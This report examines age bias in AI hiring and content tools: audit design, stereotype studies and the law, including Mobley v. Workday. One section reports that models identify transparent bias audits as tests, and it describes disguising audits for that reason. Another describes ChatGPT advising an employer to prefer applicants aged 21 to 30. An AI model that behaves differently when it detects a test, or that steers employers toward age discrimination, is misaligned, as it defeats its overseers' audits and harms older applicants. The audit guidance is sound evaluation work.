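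These resumes can be used to test whether a model can identify the better-qualified candidate. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 96% of pairs, and several other models did worse. Castleman and colleagues varied race and gender, but an auditor could use the same pairs for age. If a model chose the better candidate 96% of the time when that person was younger but only 88% of the time when that person was older, it would overlook 12% of the better older candidates and 4% of the better younger ones. This would be a more serious finding than a preference between two equally qualified candidates, because the employer would be losing better candidates.

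The auditor should change one age cue at a time, starting with the graduation year. To separate age from experience, the auditor should use the different work histories described in the section on measuring the gap. It also helps to vary the cue from obvious, such as a stated date of birth, to faint, such as the name of an old computer program. *Beyond the Name* (2026), which studied social and cultural cues in 620 resumes, found that every model detected the obvious cues perfectly and that the models differed only on faint ones.

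The number of different resumes matters more than the number of requests. Suppose the system scores resumes from one to ten, and the difference between the scores for the older and younger versions of a resume has a standard deviation of one point. The auditor needs about (2.8 ÷ 0.1)² = 784 different resumes to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 points. Scoring 12 resumes 65 times each gives a similar number of comparisons but mostly measures how the model reacts to those 12.

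### Disguising the test

Models often identify an audit as a test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests involving applications for jobs, loans and emergency care, varying race and gender but not age. In the transparent version of the test, a model ranked four copies of the same application under different names. The models were allowed to tie the candidates and did so every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

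These ties don't prove that the models were hiding a bias, because the models also tied every set in which the four copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Otherwise identical applications deserve equal ranks, so this design can't show how a model would rank real applicants, who are never identical.

The disguised version used four applications of different quality and moved the names between them, so that each group had each level of quality equally often. The models then described only 2% of the requests as fairness tests. An auditor can do the same for age. In the plan below, A is the strongest of four resumes and D the weakest, and the model ranks all four in each round:

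| Round | Resume A | Resume B | Resume C | Resume D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age 30, listed 1st | Age 40, listed 2nd | Age 50, listed 3rd | Age 60, listed 4th |
| 2 | Age 40, listed 3rd | Age 30, listed 4th | Age 60, listed 1st | Age 50, listed 2nd |
| 3 | Age 50, listed 4th | Age 60, listed 3rd | Age 30, listed 2nd | Age 40, listed 1st |
| 4 | Age 60, listed 2nd | Age 50, listed 1st | Age 40, listed 4th | Age 30, listed 3rd |

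Each resume appears once at every age and once in every position, and each age appears once in every position, so resume quality and order can't produce a difference between the average ranks of the four ages. Each round should be a separate conversation so that the model doesn't see the same resume at two ages. The auditor then repeats the process with many other sets of four resumes.

Checking whether the disguise works requires an open question. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to choose a request's purpose from a list that included a fairness test, the models chose that option for 70% of the disguised requests and 74% of similar requests that contained no contrast between groups, so the list itself was prompting the answer.

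Order mattered in this study too. Being listed first gave applicants an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender, though the data can't establish which was really larger. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race or gender was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In real use, the advantage of being first can create an age gap if a program sends the model resumes sorted by years of experience, because the applicants at the top will tend to be older or younger than the rest.

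### Checking that the audit can find a bias

An audit that finds no age gap is informative only if it would have found one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting disparities of known size in their rankings and running the usual analysis:

| Planted disparity | Disparity the analysis found | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
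| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected planted disparities of 0.25 and above, but couldn't distinguish the two smaller disparities from zero. An auditor who plants an age penalty in this way can report the smallest gap the audit would have detected instead of declaring the system free of bias.

This checks the analysis but not whether the model reads the resumes properly. To check that, the auditor needs a positive control like the one in *Minimal But Conditional*, which confirmed that the models responded to real differences in candidates' quality.

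The resumes given to each age group must also be equally good. Vohra and Ravikiran reported making a mistake here in a side experiment on prompt wording. Under one wording, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but those names had been attached to weaker applications. When the same applications were compared, the difference shrank to −0.01. An auditor can catch this problem by first scoring all the resumes without age cues and comparing the averages for those assigned to the "older" and "younger" groups.

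An audit has to use the model the way the employer does, with the same full prompt, the same form of answer (a score, a yes or no, or a ranking) and the same choice of whether the model reasons before answering. When Vohra and Ravikiran retested two models with reasoning switched on, a small advantage for Black applicants shrank from 0.075 to 0.009, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that reasoning was the cause.

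### What would show an age effect in deployed screening

The most convincing test would use an employer's real applications. Some applicants over 50 list only their recent jobs, so their graduation year is the main clue to their age. For example, a woman who graduated in 1991 might list only jobs since 2011. If an auditor changed her graduation year to 2010, she would appear to be about 38 instead of 57, with the same listed experience. The auditor would run both versions of each application through the system, with the same job description and cutoff, and count the applicants whose result changes.

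Suppose an employer has 400 such applicants. The system shortlists 60 of them with the true year and 78 with the later one, because 24 people gain a place and 6 lose one. If the year made no difference, gains and losses would be about equally common. The test statistic is

*z* = (24 − 6) ÷ √(24 + 6) = 3.29

Chance would produce an imbalance that large about 0.1% of the time. The ratio of 60 to 78 is 0.77, so the effect would also be large enough to matter. The auditor should run the unchanged resumes a second time, because some language models give different answers to the same request.

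This would show that the graduation year lowers older applicants' chances. Age might not be the only reason, since a model could treat a recent degree as more up to date. Repeating the test with a different cue, such as a first name that sounds older or younger, would help to show whether age is the cause. If both cues lower the shortlisting rate, age is the most likely explanation. If only the graduation year does, the employer can delete it and see whether the gap closes.

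The resume test leaves out applicants who list their whole careers, and they may be treated differently. For them, the employer has to compare selection rates by age among people who meet the same requirements. If both the test and this comparison favour younger applicants, that would be strong evidence that the system disadvantages older ones. If the comparison shows a gap but the test doesn't show a matching one, the cause could be another age cue or a difference in qualifications that the comparison missed.

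The employer also has to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. The reversal in racial bias that Gao and colleagues found suggests that last year's model and this year's may even favour opposite age groups.

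## Age stereotypes in generated text and images

Software can disadvantage older workers even when it doesn't score applications. For example, if an employer uses a language model and an image generator to make its careers page, and everyone on the page seems to be under 35, older people may decide not to apply. Generated content can have this effect through the people it depicts, the traits it gives them and the advice it offers. The harm is hard to measure because most studies of generated content count words or depicted characters instead of lost jobs.

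### Early evidence from sentiment analysis

Researchers found age stereotypes in language software years before ChatGPT. In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) tested 15 programs that label text as positive, neutral or negative. Companies use them to gauge opinion in product reviews and financial markets. If a program rates text as more negative because it mentions old age, public opinion about pensions will appear more negative than it is.

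The researchers took 121 sentences containing "old" from a blogging community of older adults, such as "Old age is worth waiting for", and replaced "old" with "young". They report that the programs were 66% more likely to score the "young" version as positive. This figure, which compares positive scores with neutral ones, makes the bias look more widespread than it was. The regression behind it has separate terms for different types of program, so the 66% applies only to programs that look words up in a list and were not validated on social media. For programs that learn from labeled examples, the ratio is 1.66 × 0.59 = 0.98, which means almost no difference between the two versions. When the researchers analysed each program separately, only four of the 15 were significantly more likely to score "young" sentences as positive.

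In their second test, Díaz and colleagues used ten sets of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Researchers can add and subtract these lists. In one set, "stubborn" minus "young" plus "old" gives "obstinate", while "stubborn" minus "old" plus "young" gives "courageous". They made "older" and "younger" versions of 500 common adjectives this way and put them into sentences. The "older" adjectives were about 9% less likely than a close synonym to produce a positive score, and the "younger" ones were about 9% more likely. The effect is small, but it appears even when a sentence doesn't mention age.

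The researchers then tried to correct the bias in a simple classifier that they trained on more than a million tweets. On average, it gave "young" sentences a 58.7% chance of being positive and "old" ones 52.0%. When they deleted the 13,781 tweets that contained either word and retrained it, the gap fell from 6.7 percentage points to 0.6. Much of this improvement follows from the classifier's design, because it counts words and ignores their order, so a word missing from its training data has little influence on the score. The deletion doesn't remove subtler associations, as Díaz and colleagues acknowledge. Developers of language models could hardly use this method, because a model trained on no text about old age couldn't write sensibly about it.

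### Whom the models depict

Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 for 500-word stories on 22 everyday topics, such as online banking and career growth. Each prompt asked for a story "for" a younger adult, a person or an older adult. The researchers collected 594 stories and used another model, Claude Opus 5.5, to estimate the main character's age and record who solved the central problem and who helped.

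| | "A younger adult" | "A person" | "An older adult" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median age of main character | 23 | 30 | 72 |
| Main characters aged 40 to 59 | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Main character solves the problem | 57% | 68% | 46% |

When the prompt gave no age, the models usually wrote about someone young. In stories about employment and career growth, the median age was 26. Of the 198 stories about "a person", 15 had a main character aged 60 or over, and Gemini wrote all 15. People in their forties and fifties were rare under every prompt, although they make up a large part of the workforce. An employer that asks a model for sample staff profiles or training scenarios may also get mostly young people.

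Only 24% of the stories about "a person" stated an age, so Claude had to infer most ages from details such as career stage. But the median age was also 30 in the stories that stated one. The other two prompts were ambiguous, because a story "for an older adult" could mean one for an older reader. The words "younger" and "older" may also have pushed the models towards extreme ages.

*AI ageism* uses the term "visual ageism" for showing too few older people in pictures or showing them in a prejudiced way. Guilbeault and colleagues found a related gender pattern in which women looked younger than men in online images and ChatGPT gave women lower ages in the resumes it wrote.

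In *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images*, Martens, Virgin and colleagues (2025) examined whether images of older people improved over time. They entered the same 31 prompts, such as "frail older adult" and "dementia", into OpenAI's DALL-E 2 in late 2022 and again in September 2023, producing 164 images each time. Ten raters judged the gender, race, social class and facial expression of the people in the 300 usable images. White people appeared about five times as often as people of other races in both years, though the average count of Asian people rose from 20 to 31.

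The paper's discussion says that negative expressions outnumbered positive and neutral ones, but in its results the three did not differ significantly in either year. The researchers also had no pictures of younger people for comparison, and a prompt such as "dementia" encourages a worried face. The study is good evidence that DALL-E 2 drew a narrow range of older people, but it doesn't show that the generator made them look unhappy. OpenAI has since withdrawn DALL-E 2, so the results may not apply to current generators.

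### Which traits they get

Sojib and colleagues report that younger characters helped the main character in 55% of the stories about older adults, while older characters helped in 30% of those about younger adults. They conclude that the models often cast older people as recipients of support. But most people a 72-year-old meets are younger, so a high figure is expected. Peers helped in about 30% of the stories about younger adults and 8% of those about older adults. Adding the two kinds of help gives about 60% for younger main characters and 63% for older ones, so the models gave both groups about the same amount of help, though older characters seldom had a capable friend their own age.

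Older characters were also less likely to solve the problem themselves, but the difference was not statistically significant and came almost entirely from Llama's output, where 33% of older characters did so, compared with 64% of younger ones.

The researchers' close reading of the stories gives better evidence of a stereotype. In one story, a daughter decides to renovate her father's home and tells him it is for his safety. In another, an automated refrigerator locks a drawer to protect its owner. Younger characters more often received advice and then made their own decisions. The researchers did not count these scenes, so it is unclear how common they were.

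Hong and Choi (2025) studied traits more directly in *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI's GPT 4o model*. They had GPT-4o write 100 personality descriptions for a person of each age from 10 to 90, in ten-year steps. They scored the sentences for warmth and competence, two dimensions that psychologists use to classify stereotypes. People often stereotype older adults as warm but not very competent, which leads to pity.

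GPT-4o's descriptions fit this stereotype only in part. Competence scores were highest at age 30 and fell steadily from 60. Warmth was highest at 40 and then dipped slightly, so the model described older people as warmer than teenagers but not warmer than the middle-aged. The word counts show more precisely what changed. These are shares of all the words in the descriptions, calculated from the published counts:

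| Type of word | Age 30 | Age 60 | Age 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words about ability | 7.5% | 10.3% | 8.5% |
| Positive words about assertiveness | 7.0% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Negative words about either | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o used more words about ability for a 90-year-old than for a 30-year-old, but far fewer about assertiveness. Some of this may be accurate, since few 90-year-olds are planning a career, and the prompt asked for a generalisation. But the drop in assertiveness was already clear at 60, when many people still work. A recruiter who held the same view might trust a 60-year-old applicant to do the job well but not consider them to lead a new project.

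The descriptions of people aged 70, 80 and 90 were also more alike than those of people aged 30, 40 and 50. Similarities ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for the older ages and from 0.21 to 0.53 for the younger ones, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of descriptions point in the same direction.

### Messages written for an age group

Organisations can also use a language model to write a different message for each audience. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large write 50-word messages urging people to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. Each prompt gave the recipient's gender and one of four age groups. For 1,320 of the messages, the prompt also gave a region of the United States and a theme such as patriotism. The prompts for another 48 gave neither a region nor a theme.

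Islam concludes that messages for younger people tend to be more assertive and those for older people warmer. The detailed figures give this little support. The warmth result comes from the 48 messages without context, only four for each age group from each model. The measure compares how often warm words appear in one group's messages and in those of the other three, so it can't be far above one for every group. Llama's published values range from 2.8 to 10.5 across the four groups, so they can't have been calculated as the paper describes. Even if the values are correct, warmth is highest for people aged 45 to 64 in all three models, and GPT-4o's competence value is highest for those aged 65 and over.

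The larger set is more informative. Islam scored each message for persuasive force by adding three parts:

force = (*H* − *L*) ÷ (*H* + *L*) + (*C* − *D*) ÷ (*C* + *D*) + 0.1 × *I*

*H* and *L* count verbs that suggest high and low control over events, *C* counts words of certainty such as "must", *D* counts words of doubt such as "might", and *I* counts commands. GPT-4o wrote most forcefully to people aged 45 to 64 (0.57) and least forcefully to those aged 65 and over (0.34). Mistral did the reverse, scoring 0.10 for people aged 45 to 64 and 0.32 for those aged 65 and over. Llama's scores varied little by age. The three models shared no age pattern in persuasive force, but all of them wrote less formally to people aged 18 to 24.

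The prompts asked for messages aimed at a particular age group, so some tailoring is what the user requested. Mentioning heating bills in retirement doesn't harm a 70-year-old. Tailoring puts readers at a disadvantage when it leaves out something they would want, for example when a recruitment message offers promotion to 25-year-olds but only friendly colleagues to 60-year-olds. Islam's messages were all about energy, so they don't show whether models do this in recruitment.

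### Why filters miss patronising stereotypes

Hostile ageism is the view that older people are a burden or should make way for the young. Patronising ageism, which researchers call benevolent ageism, is friendly but assumes that older people are less capable and need help or protection, even if they haven't asked for it. Either can deprive someone of a job or promotion. For example, a manager may pass over a 60-year-old for promotion because they think she is useless or because they think she deserves a rest.

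Younger people can be patronised too. In examples from *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025), a model told to play an old person answering a young one used words such as "kid" and "my dear".

A filter for offensive language checks for insults, threats and a hostile tone, but the sentence about Margaret in the title of Sojib and colleagues' paper contains none of these. It praises her, but "despite her age" makes sense only if readers expect people her age not to want change. In GPT-4o's personality descriptions, the stereotype lies mainly in what is left out. Words about assertiveness become rarer as age rises, which a filter can't detect if it checks one text at a time. Detecting this requires comparing many texts about people of different ages.

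Sentiment scores don't solve this, because patronising text is often cheerful and so will tend to score well. Some of the programs that Díaz and colleagues tested would also give a harmless sentence a lower score for containing "old". Islam found almost no correlation between persuasive force and a standard sentiment score (at most 0.13 in either direction), so sentiment is a poor guide to whether a message is confident or hesitant.

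Sojib and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which language models expressed less hostile ageism than people did but about as much benevolent ageism. One plausible explanation is that developers train models not to insult people, and patronising remarks don't count as insults.

### What ChatGPT advises employers

Stereotypes affect hiring more directly when an employer asks a chatbot for advice. In *Over 45 and looking for a job?*, Blackham (2026) told ChatGPT that she was an employer in the technology industry looking for workers with "enthusiasm and new ideas", and asked which age group to employ. It recommended people aged 21 to 30, suggested also considering those aged 30 to 45, and did not mention anyone older. It then offered to draft a job advertisement, and the draft included the phrases "fail fast", "fast-moving" and "a fresh perspective".

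Blackham thinks this wording would put older workers off. She didn't test that, but the experiment by Burn, Firoozi and Ladd shows that ageist phrases in real advertisements can make the applicant pool younger. The text patterns that Fokkens and colleagues used would probably miss these phrases, because the patterns match more explicit wording such as "young" or "student".

When Blackham repeated the question some months later, ChatGPT suggested people in their "30s–50s". Only the first answer left out people in their fifties, but both left out people over 60. Two answers are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens. If one answer in two excludes a group, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 99%. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 repetitions, all with the same version of the model.

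The question also encouraged an answer with an age range, and the phrase "enthusiasm and new ideas" may have led to a young one. An auditor could test this by replacing the phrase with "reliability and sound judgment" and comparing the answers.

By Blackham's account, ChatGPT named a preferred age range both times instead of advising against choosing workers by age. A test this small can show that such a failure is possible in ordinary use, but not that ChatGPT usually gives this advice. Blackham also cites surveys in which about 58% of workers worldwide regularly use AI at work. Even a rare answer of this kind could therefore reach many employers, which is a good reason to run a larger test.

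### Fixes

Few researchers have tested ways to reduce age stereotypes in generated content. The methods that Chu and colleagues reviewed were for systems that interpret images rather than generate them. *DebFilter*, which changes the apparent age of people in generated pictures, could help correct which ages a generator depicts, but making a person look older doesn't improve the role they are shown in.

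The simplest fix is to name an age group in the prompt. In the story experiment, asking for "an older adult" put older people in the stories, but only 2% of the main characters were aged 40 to 59, and the stories also included the scenes of younger relatives taking over. Stating an exact age may work better for people in midlife. In Hong and Choi's descriptions, GPT-4o's competence scores for 50-year-olds were close to those for 30-year-olds and began to decline only at 60. Nobody has tested whether an exact age also improves the plots of stories.

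Switching to another model may not help. *A comparative study of age-related stereotypes* (Hong and Choi, 2026) found that GPT-4o and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek both described older adults as having fewer ambitions and goals.

Sojib and colleagues suggest generating many stories on the same topic, checking whether older characters keep getting the same problems and roles, and involving older adults in the review. They haven't tested whether this leads to better stories, but an employer can use the same approach to look for age stereotypes. For example, it could have a model write development plans for two employees with identical records, one aged 31 and the other 59, and count how many of each employee's plans mention promotion. If the true rates were 60% for the younger employee and 40% for the older one, about 100 plans for each would give an 80% chance of detecting the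 difference. A reviewer should also note whether each plan lets the employee choose their own goals, because counting mentions of promotion would miss this.

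## What the law requires of automated hiring tools

An age gap in a system's selections can be legal. The employer may have an accepted reason for the practice that causes it, and in some American states applicants can't use federal age law to challenge a practice that doesn't explicitly use age. The main American case on screening software began in 2023 and hasn't reached trial, so most of what follows concerns what a claimant would have to prove.

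### Proving age discrimination under US federal law

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over and applies to employers with at least 20 employees. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the Act lets employers favour older workers over younger ones, even when both are over 40.

The Supreme Court held in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) that a claimant who alleges disparate treatment must prove that the employer would have acted differently but for their age. A formula that deducts points for an early birth year would be strong evidence, but one that deducts points for a long career is a harder case, because the Court held in *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993) that age and years of service are different things, even though they usually rise together. The Court did not decide whether an employer may use years of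 service as a stand-in for age. An employer that openly sets an age limit must show that age is a genuine qualification for the job, which is rarely possible outside safety-critical work.

Disparate impact claims don't require proof of intent. The claimant has to show a significant disparate impact on a protected group, identify a specific practice, and show that this practice caused the impact. Selection rates by age can establish the first point but not the other two. An applicant who knows only that a company hires few people over 50 can't tell whether the software, the advertisement or the interviewers are responsible.

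The employer can argue that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age, but has to prove it under *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008). This defence is easier than "business necessity", which employers must show in race and sex cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. A reasonable practice can be lawful even if a less harmful one would have worked as well. A hospital that asks for recent intensive care experience has an obvious reason, but an employer would find it much harder to justify a model that gives lower scores to applicants with long careers for reasons nobody can explain.

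Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) regulations list considerations relevant to this defence, including how closely the factor relates to the employer's stated purpose, whether the employer assessed the factor's effect on older workers, and what the employer did to reduce the harm. The ADEA doesn't require an audit, but an employer that has never run one will have less evidence to support its defence in court.

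Courts also disagree about whether workers can base a claim on figures for only part of the over-40 group. In the invented example earlier, the over-40s as a whole pass the four-fifths rule although applicants in their 50s do very badly. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), a federal appeals court allowed workers over 50 to rely on figures for their own age group. Three other appeals courts had rejected such claims, reasoning that the Act protects everyone over 40 as one group. In those courts, favourable treatment of people in their 40s could defeat a claim by people in their 50s.

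### A rule that rejected people by birth date

The EEOC did not need a statistical argument against iTutorGroup, the tutoring company whose software rejected applicants above set ages. According to the agency's complaint, a rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, as in a paired-resume test, and the company offered her an interview.

The software compared a date of birth with a fixed limit, which is disparate treatment in its simplest form. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023, so the case produced no ruling on what the ADEA requires of software. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) doesn't appear to count it as an AI case, since it states that the EEOC had never brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI. The distinction matters for applicants because an age penalty that a model has learned is much harder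 to prove in court than a written age limit.

### Can applicants challenge a neutral rule?

Dale Kleber was 58 when he applied for a job as a lawyer at CareFusion, a medical products company. The advertisement asked for at least three and "no more than 7 years" of relevant experience. Kleber had far more, and the company hired a 29-year-old without interviewing him.

His claim depended on two paragraphs of the ADEA. One forbids employers to refuse to hire "any individual" because of age. The other, on which disparate impact claims rest, forbids them to "limit, segregate, or classify" their employees in a way that deprives "any individual" of opportunities or harms that person's "status as an employee". In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled eight to four that the second paragraph covers only people who already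 work for the employer. The majority pointed out that Congress had added "applicants for employment" to the matching paragraph of Title VII in 1972 but had not changed the ADEA.

The dissenting judges relied on the words "any individual" and objected that the majority's reading protects an employee who seeks a transfer but not an outsider who applies for the same post. The result is strange for a law intended to help older people find work, but the words "his employees" are hard to ignore. In 2016, the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, had reached the same conclusion as the majority. The Supreme Court declined to hear Kleber's appeal.

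In those six states, an applicant who faces an experience cap in a screening system has to prove under the ADEA that the employer used the cap because of age. Elsewhere, it is less settled whether applicants can bring disparate impact claims. A federal court in California allowed such claims in 2017, and Judge Rita Lin of the same court did so again in March 2026, in the Workday case. According to HR Dive (2026), Workday argued that the ADEA didn't cover applicants because Congress had tried and failed to amend it to cover them, and Lin replied that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments.

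Workday also relied on *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to federal agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes. Lin held that the 2017 decision hadn't depended on such deference, and that she could still find the EEOC's long-standing view persuasive. In July 2026 a judge refused to allow an immediate appeal on the point, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

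The legal commentator Heather Bussing thinks the March ruling changed very little. Bussing writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that applicants have brought such claims for years, and that a law nobody could use against discriminatory hiring policies would defeat its own purpose. This is a fair description of the law in California, but it omits the two appeals courts that disagree. Their rulings give Workday a serious argument if the case is appealed.

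### Is the vendor liable?

In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, but not the employers that had turned him down, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. His resume gave his graduation year as 1995, which indicates his age.

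Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. Workday then argued that anti-discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, not companies that sell software. The ADEA defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Lin held in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024) that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional part of hiring to it, such as rejecting applicants. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading resumes.

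Under her ruling, the maker of a spreadsheet program isn't liable if an employer uses it to sort applicants by birth date and discard everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, do take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. A vendor that supplies only a keyword filter is probably closer to the spreadsheet maker, and one that supplies a trained ranking model is closer to Workday.

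Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor deliberately builds a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers buy it without knowing. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so unless the vendor could be held liable, no one would be liable for intentional discrimination. But she dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday itself had intended to discriminate. She also dismissed his claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers.

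A weak point in the agency theory is that an agent normally works under someone else's control, but an employer can't inspect a vendor's private model, let alone direct it. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) answers that the right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. Employers keep that right, Chang argues, because they can switch features off, audit the results and overrule them. The argument is reasonable, but Workday uses the same facts to argue that employers made the decisions, since they can overrule every score.

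The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024, but in January 2025 it removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. As Chang points out, neither step changed the statutes. People can still sue, but they are less likely to get the government's help.

### The fight over the 15,000 claims

In a collective action under the ADEA, members must opt in and be "similarly situated". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), which Lin signed in May, allowed Mobley to invite others to join. The collective consists of people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". This means Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result wasn't a recommendation,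 and either the employer saw the result or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

Applicants don't have to show that they were qualified. The alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, and an applicant can suffer it without being the best candidate, though qualifications may matter later for compensation. Workday objected that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its platform in the period. Lin noted that this figure did not account for the limits in the collective's definition. It also counts applications rather than people, and one person may have sent hundreds. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reports that Lin ruled in July 2025 that the collective would still include people whom Workday had assessed with HiredScore, a product it acquired in 2024.

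Preliminary certification is easy to obtain. The judge relies mainly on the allegations, and the only result is that the court sends out notices. The case has now reached the stricter review that follows once both sides have exchanged evidence. On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked Lin to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The two sides' positions below come from Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) and the court's orders.

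| Question | Plaintiffs | Workday | Decided so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did its AI assess these people? | They applied through Workday, and some got rejections within hours | For the overwhelming majority there is "no evidence" of it | Nothing |
| Did it disadvantage older applicants? | It learns from employers' existing staff and repeats their biases | It assesses qualifications and isn't trained to use or identify age | Nothing |
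| Who rejected them? | Employers delegated screening to the software | Recruiters at each employer made the decisions | A vendor can be liable if the allegations are true |
| Can one case cover everyone? | One AI system put them all at a disadvantage | Two companies built the three features, and each customer configures them | Yes, but only provisionally |

The second row shows the plaintiffs' biggest problem. Workday says their expert gave no opinion on causation. It also says the expert didn't analyse age, because the data Workday had to hand over contained no ages. If that is right, the plaintiffs have not yet shown any age gap, more than three years into the case. They may be able to estimate ages from graduation year or work experience, which Lin suggested in 2025 as ways to identify members of the collective, and could then compare scores by age.

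Workday also says that the people who joined the lawsuit describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether they applied to the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature or to the nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection have mostly been rejected, so their accounts would look alike even if the feature harmed older applicants. A better test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at each employer before and after it switched the feature on. If the adverse impact ratio fell from 0.9 to 0.7 at those employers and stayed level at the others, the feature would be the likely cause.

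Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members can still sue individually, but few could afford the statistical work needed to challenge a single rejection. Breaking it up may therefore end most of the claims in practice, without establishing whether the software discriminates.

### New York City, California, Colorado and Connecticut

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools every year, a public summary of the results and notice to applicants. The audit omits age because its categories come from a federal staffing form that has no age column. A separate city law bans age discrimination, so an employer can still lose an age discrimination case even if its published audit shows no problems.

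Violations of the audit law carry fines of up to $1,500 each a day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but enforcement has also been weak. When the state comptroller's auditors re-examined 32 companies that the city had checked, they found at least 17 possible violations where the city had found one.

Like the ADEA, California's employment discrimination law protects people aged 40 and over. Since 1 October 2025, the state's regulations have expressly applied it to automated decision systems. Employers must keep the related data for four years. A court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recently and how good the test was. Employers can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is a business necessity, which is a stricter standard than the federal "reasonable factor".

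California law may also protect applicants outside California. In June 2026 Lin allowed the Workday plaintiffs' state claims to proceed because they allege that the company designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under state law, a vendor acting as an agent is liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is liable too, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. A rejected applicant in Illinois, where *Kleber* blocks the federal claim, could therefore have another way to sue a California vendor.

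Colorado's 2024 AI law includes age in its definition of algorithmic discrimination. HR Dive reported in March 2026 that the law was due to take effect at the end of June and would require employers to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. The state had already postponed it once, so employers need to check which version and date currently apply.

Connecticut has taken a narrower approach. Under its Senate Bill 5, in force since 1 October 2026, employers can't use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, Mills reports. The applicant must still prove discrimination.

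Colorado and Connecticut also bar employers, with some exceptions, from requesting an applicant's age, date of birth or graduation dates on an initial application form. These laws remove the most informative age cues from the form, but an applicant may still upload a resume that contains them, and a parser will read it.

### When EU law allows age distinctions

The EU's Employment Equality Directive of 2000 protects people of every age. Unlike the EU's rules on race, it lets governments and employers justify even explicit distinctions by age if these serve a legitimate aim, such as employment policy or vocational training, by appropriate and necessary means. The directive gives the example of a maximum recruitment age based on the training a job requires or the need for a reasonable period of work before retirement.

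The EU's Court of Justice applies this test closely. In *Age Concern England* (2009), it distinguished public-interest aims from an employer's private reasons, such as cutting costs or improving competitiveness. An employer that told its software to reject everyone over 45 because younger staff are cheaper would therefore struggle to justify the rule. Physical demands can justify an age limit, but only with evidence. In *Wolf* (2010), the Court accepted a maximum recruitment age of 30 for Frankfurt firefighters. It rejected the same limit for local police officers in Oviedo in *Vital Pérez* (2014), where the duties were less demanding and physical tests could identify who was fit enough.

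Under the directive, a neutral criterion such as an experience cap counts as indirect discrimination if it puts an age group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. This test is harder for employers to meet than the American defence, because a cap isn't necessary if a less harmful criterion would achieve the same aim. For example, an employer worried that experienced applicants will expect too high a salary could instead state the salary in the advertisement. The directive also expressly covers applicants, so the dispute in *Kleber* doesn't arise.

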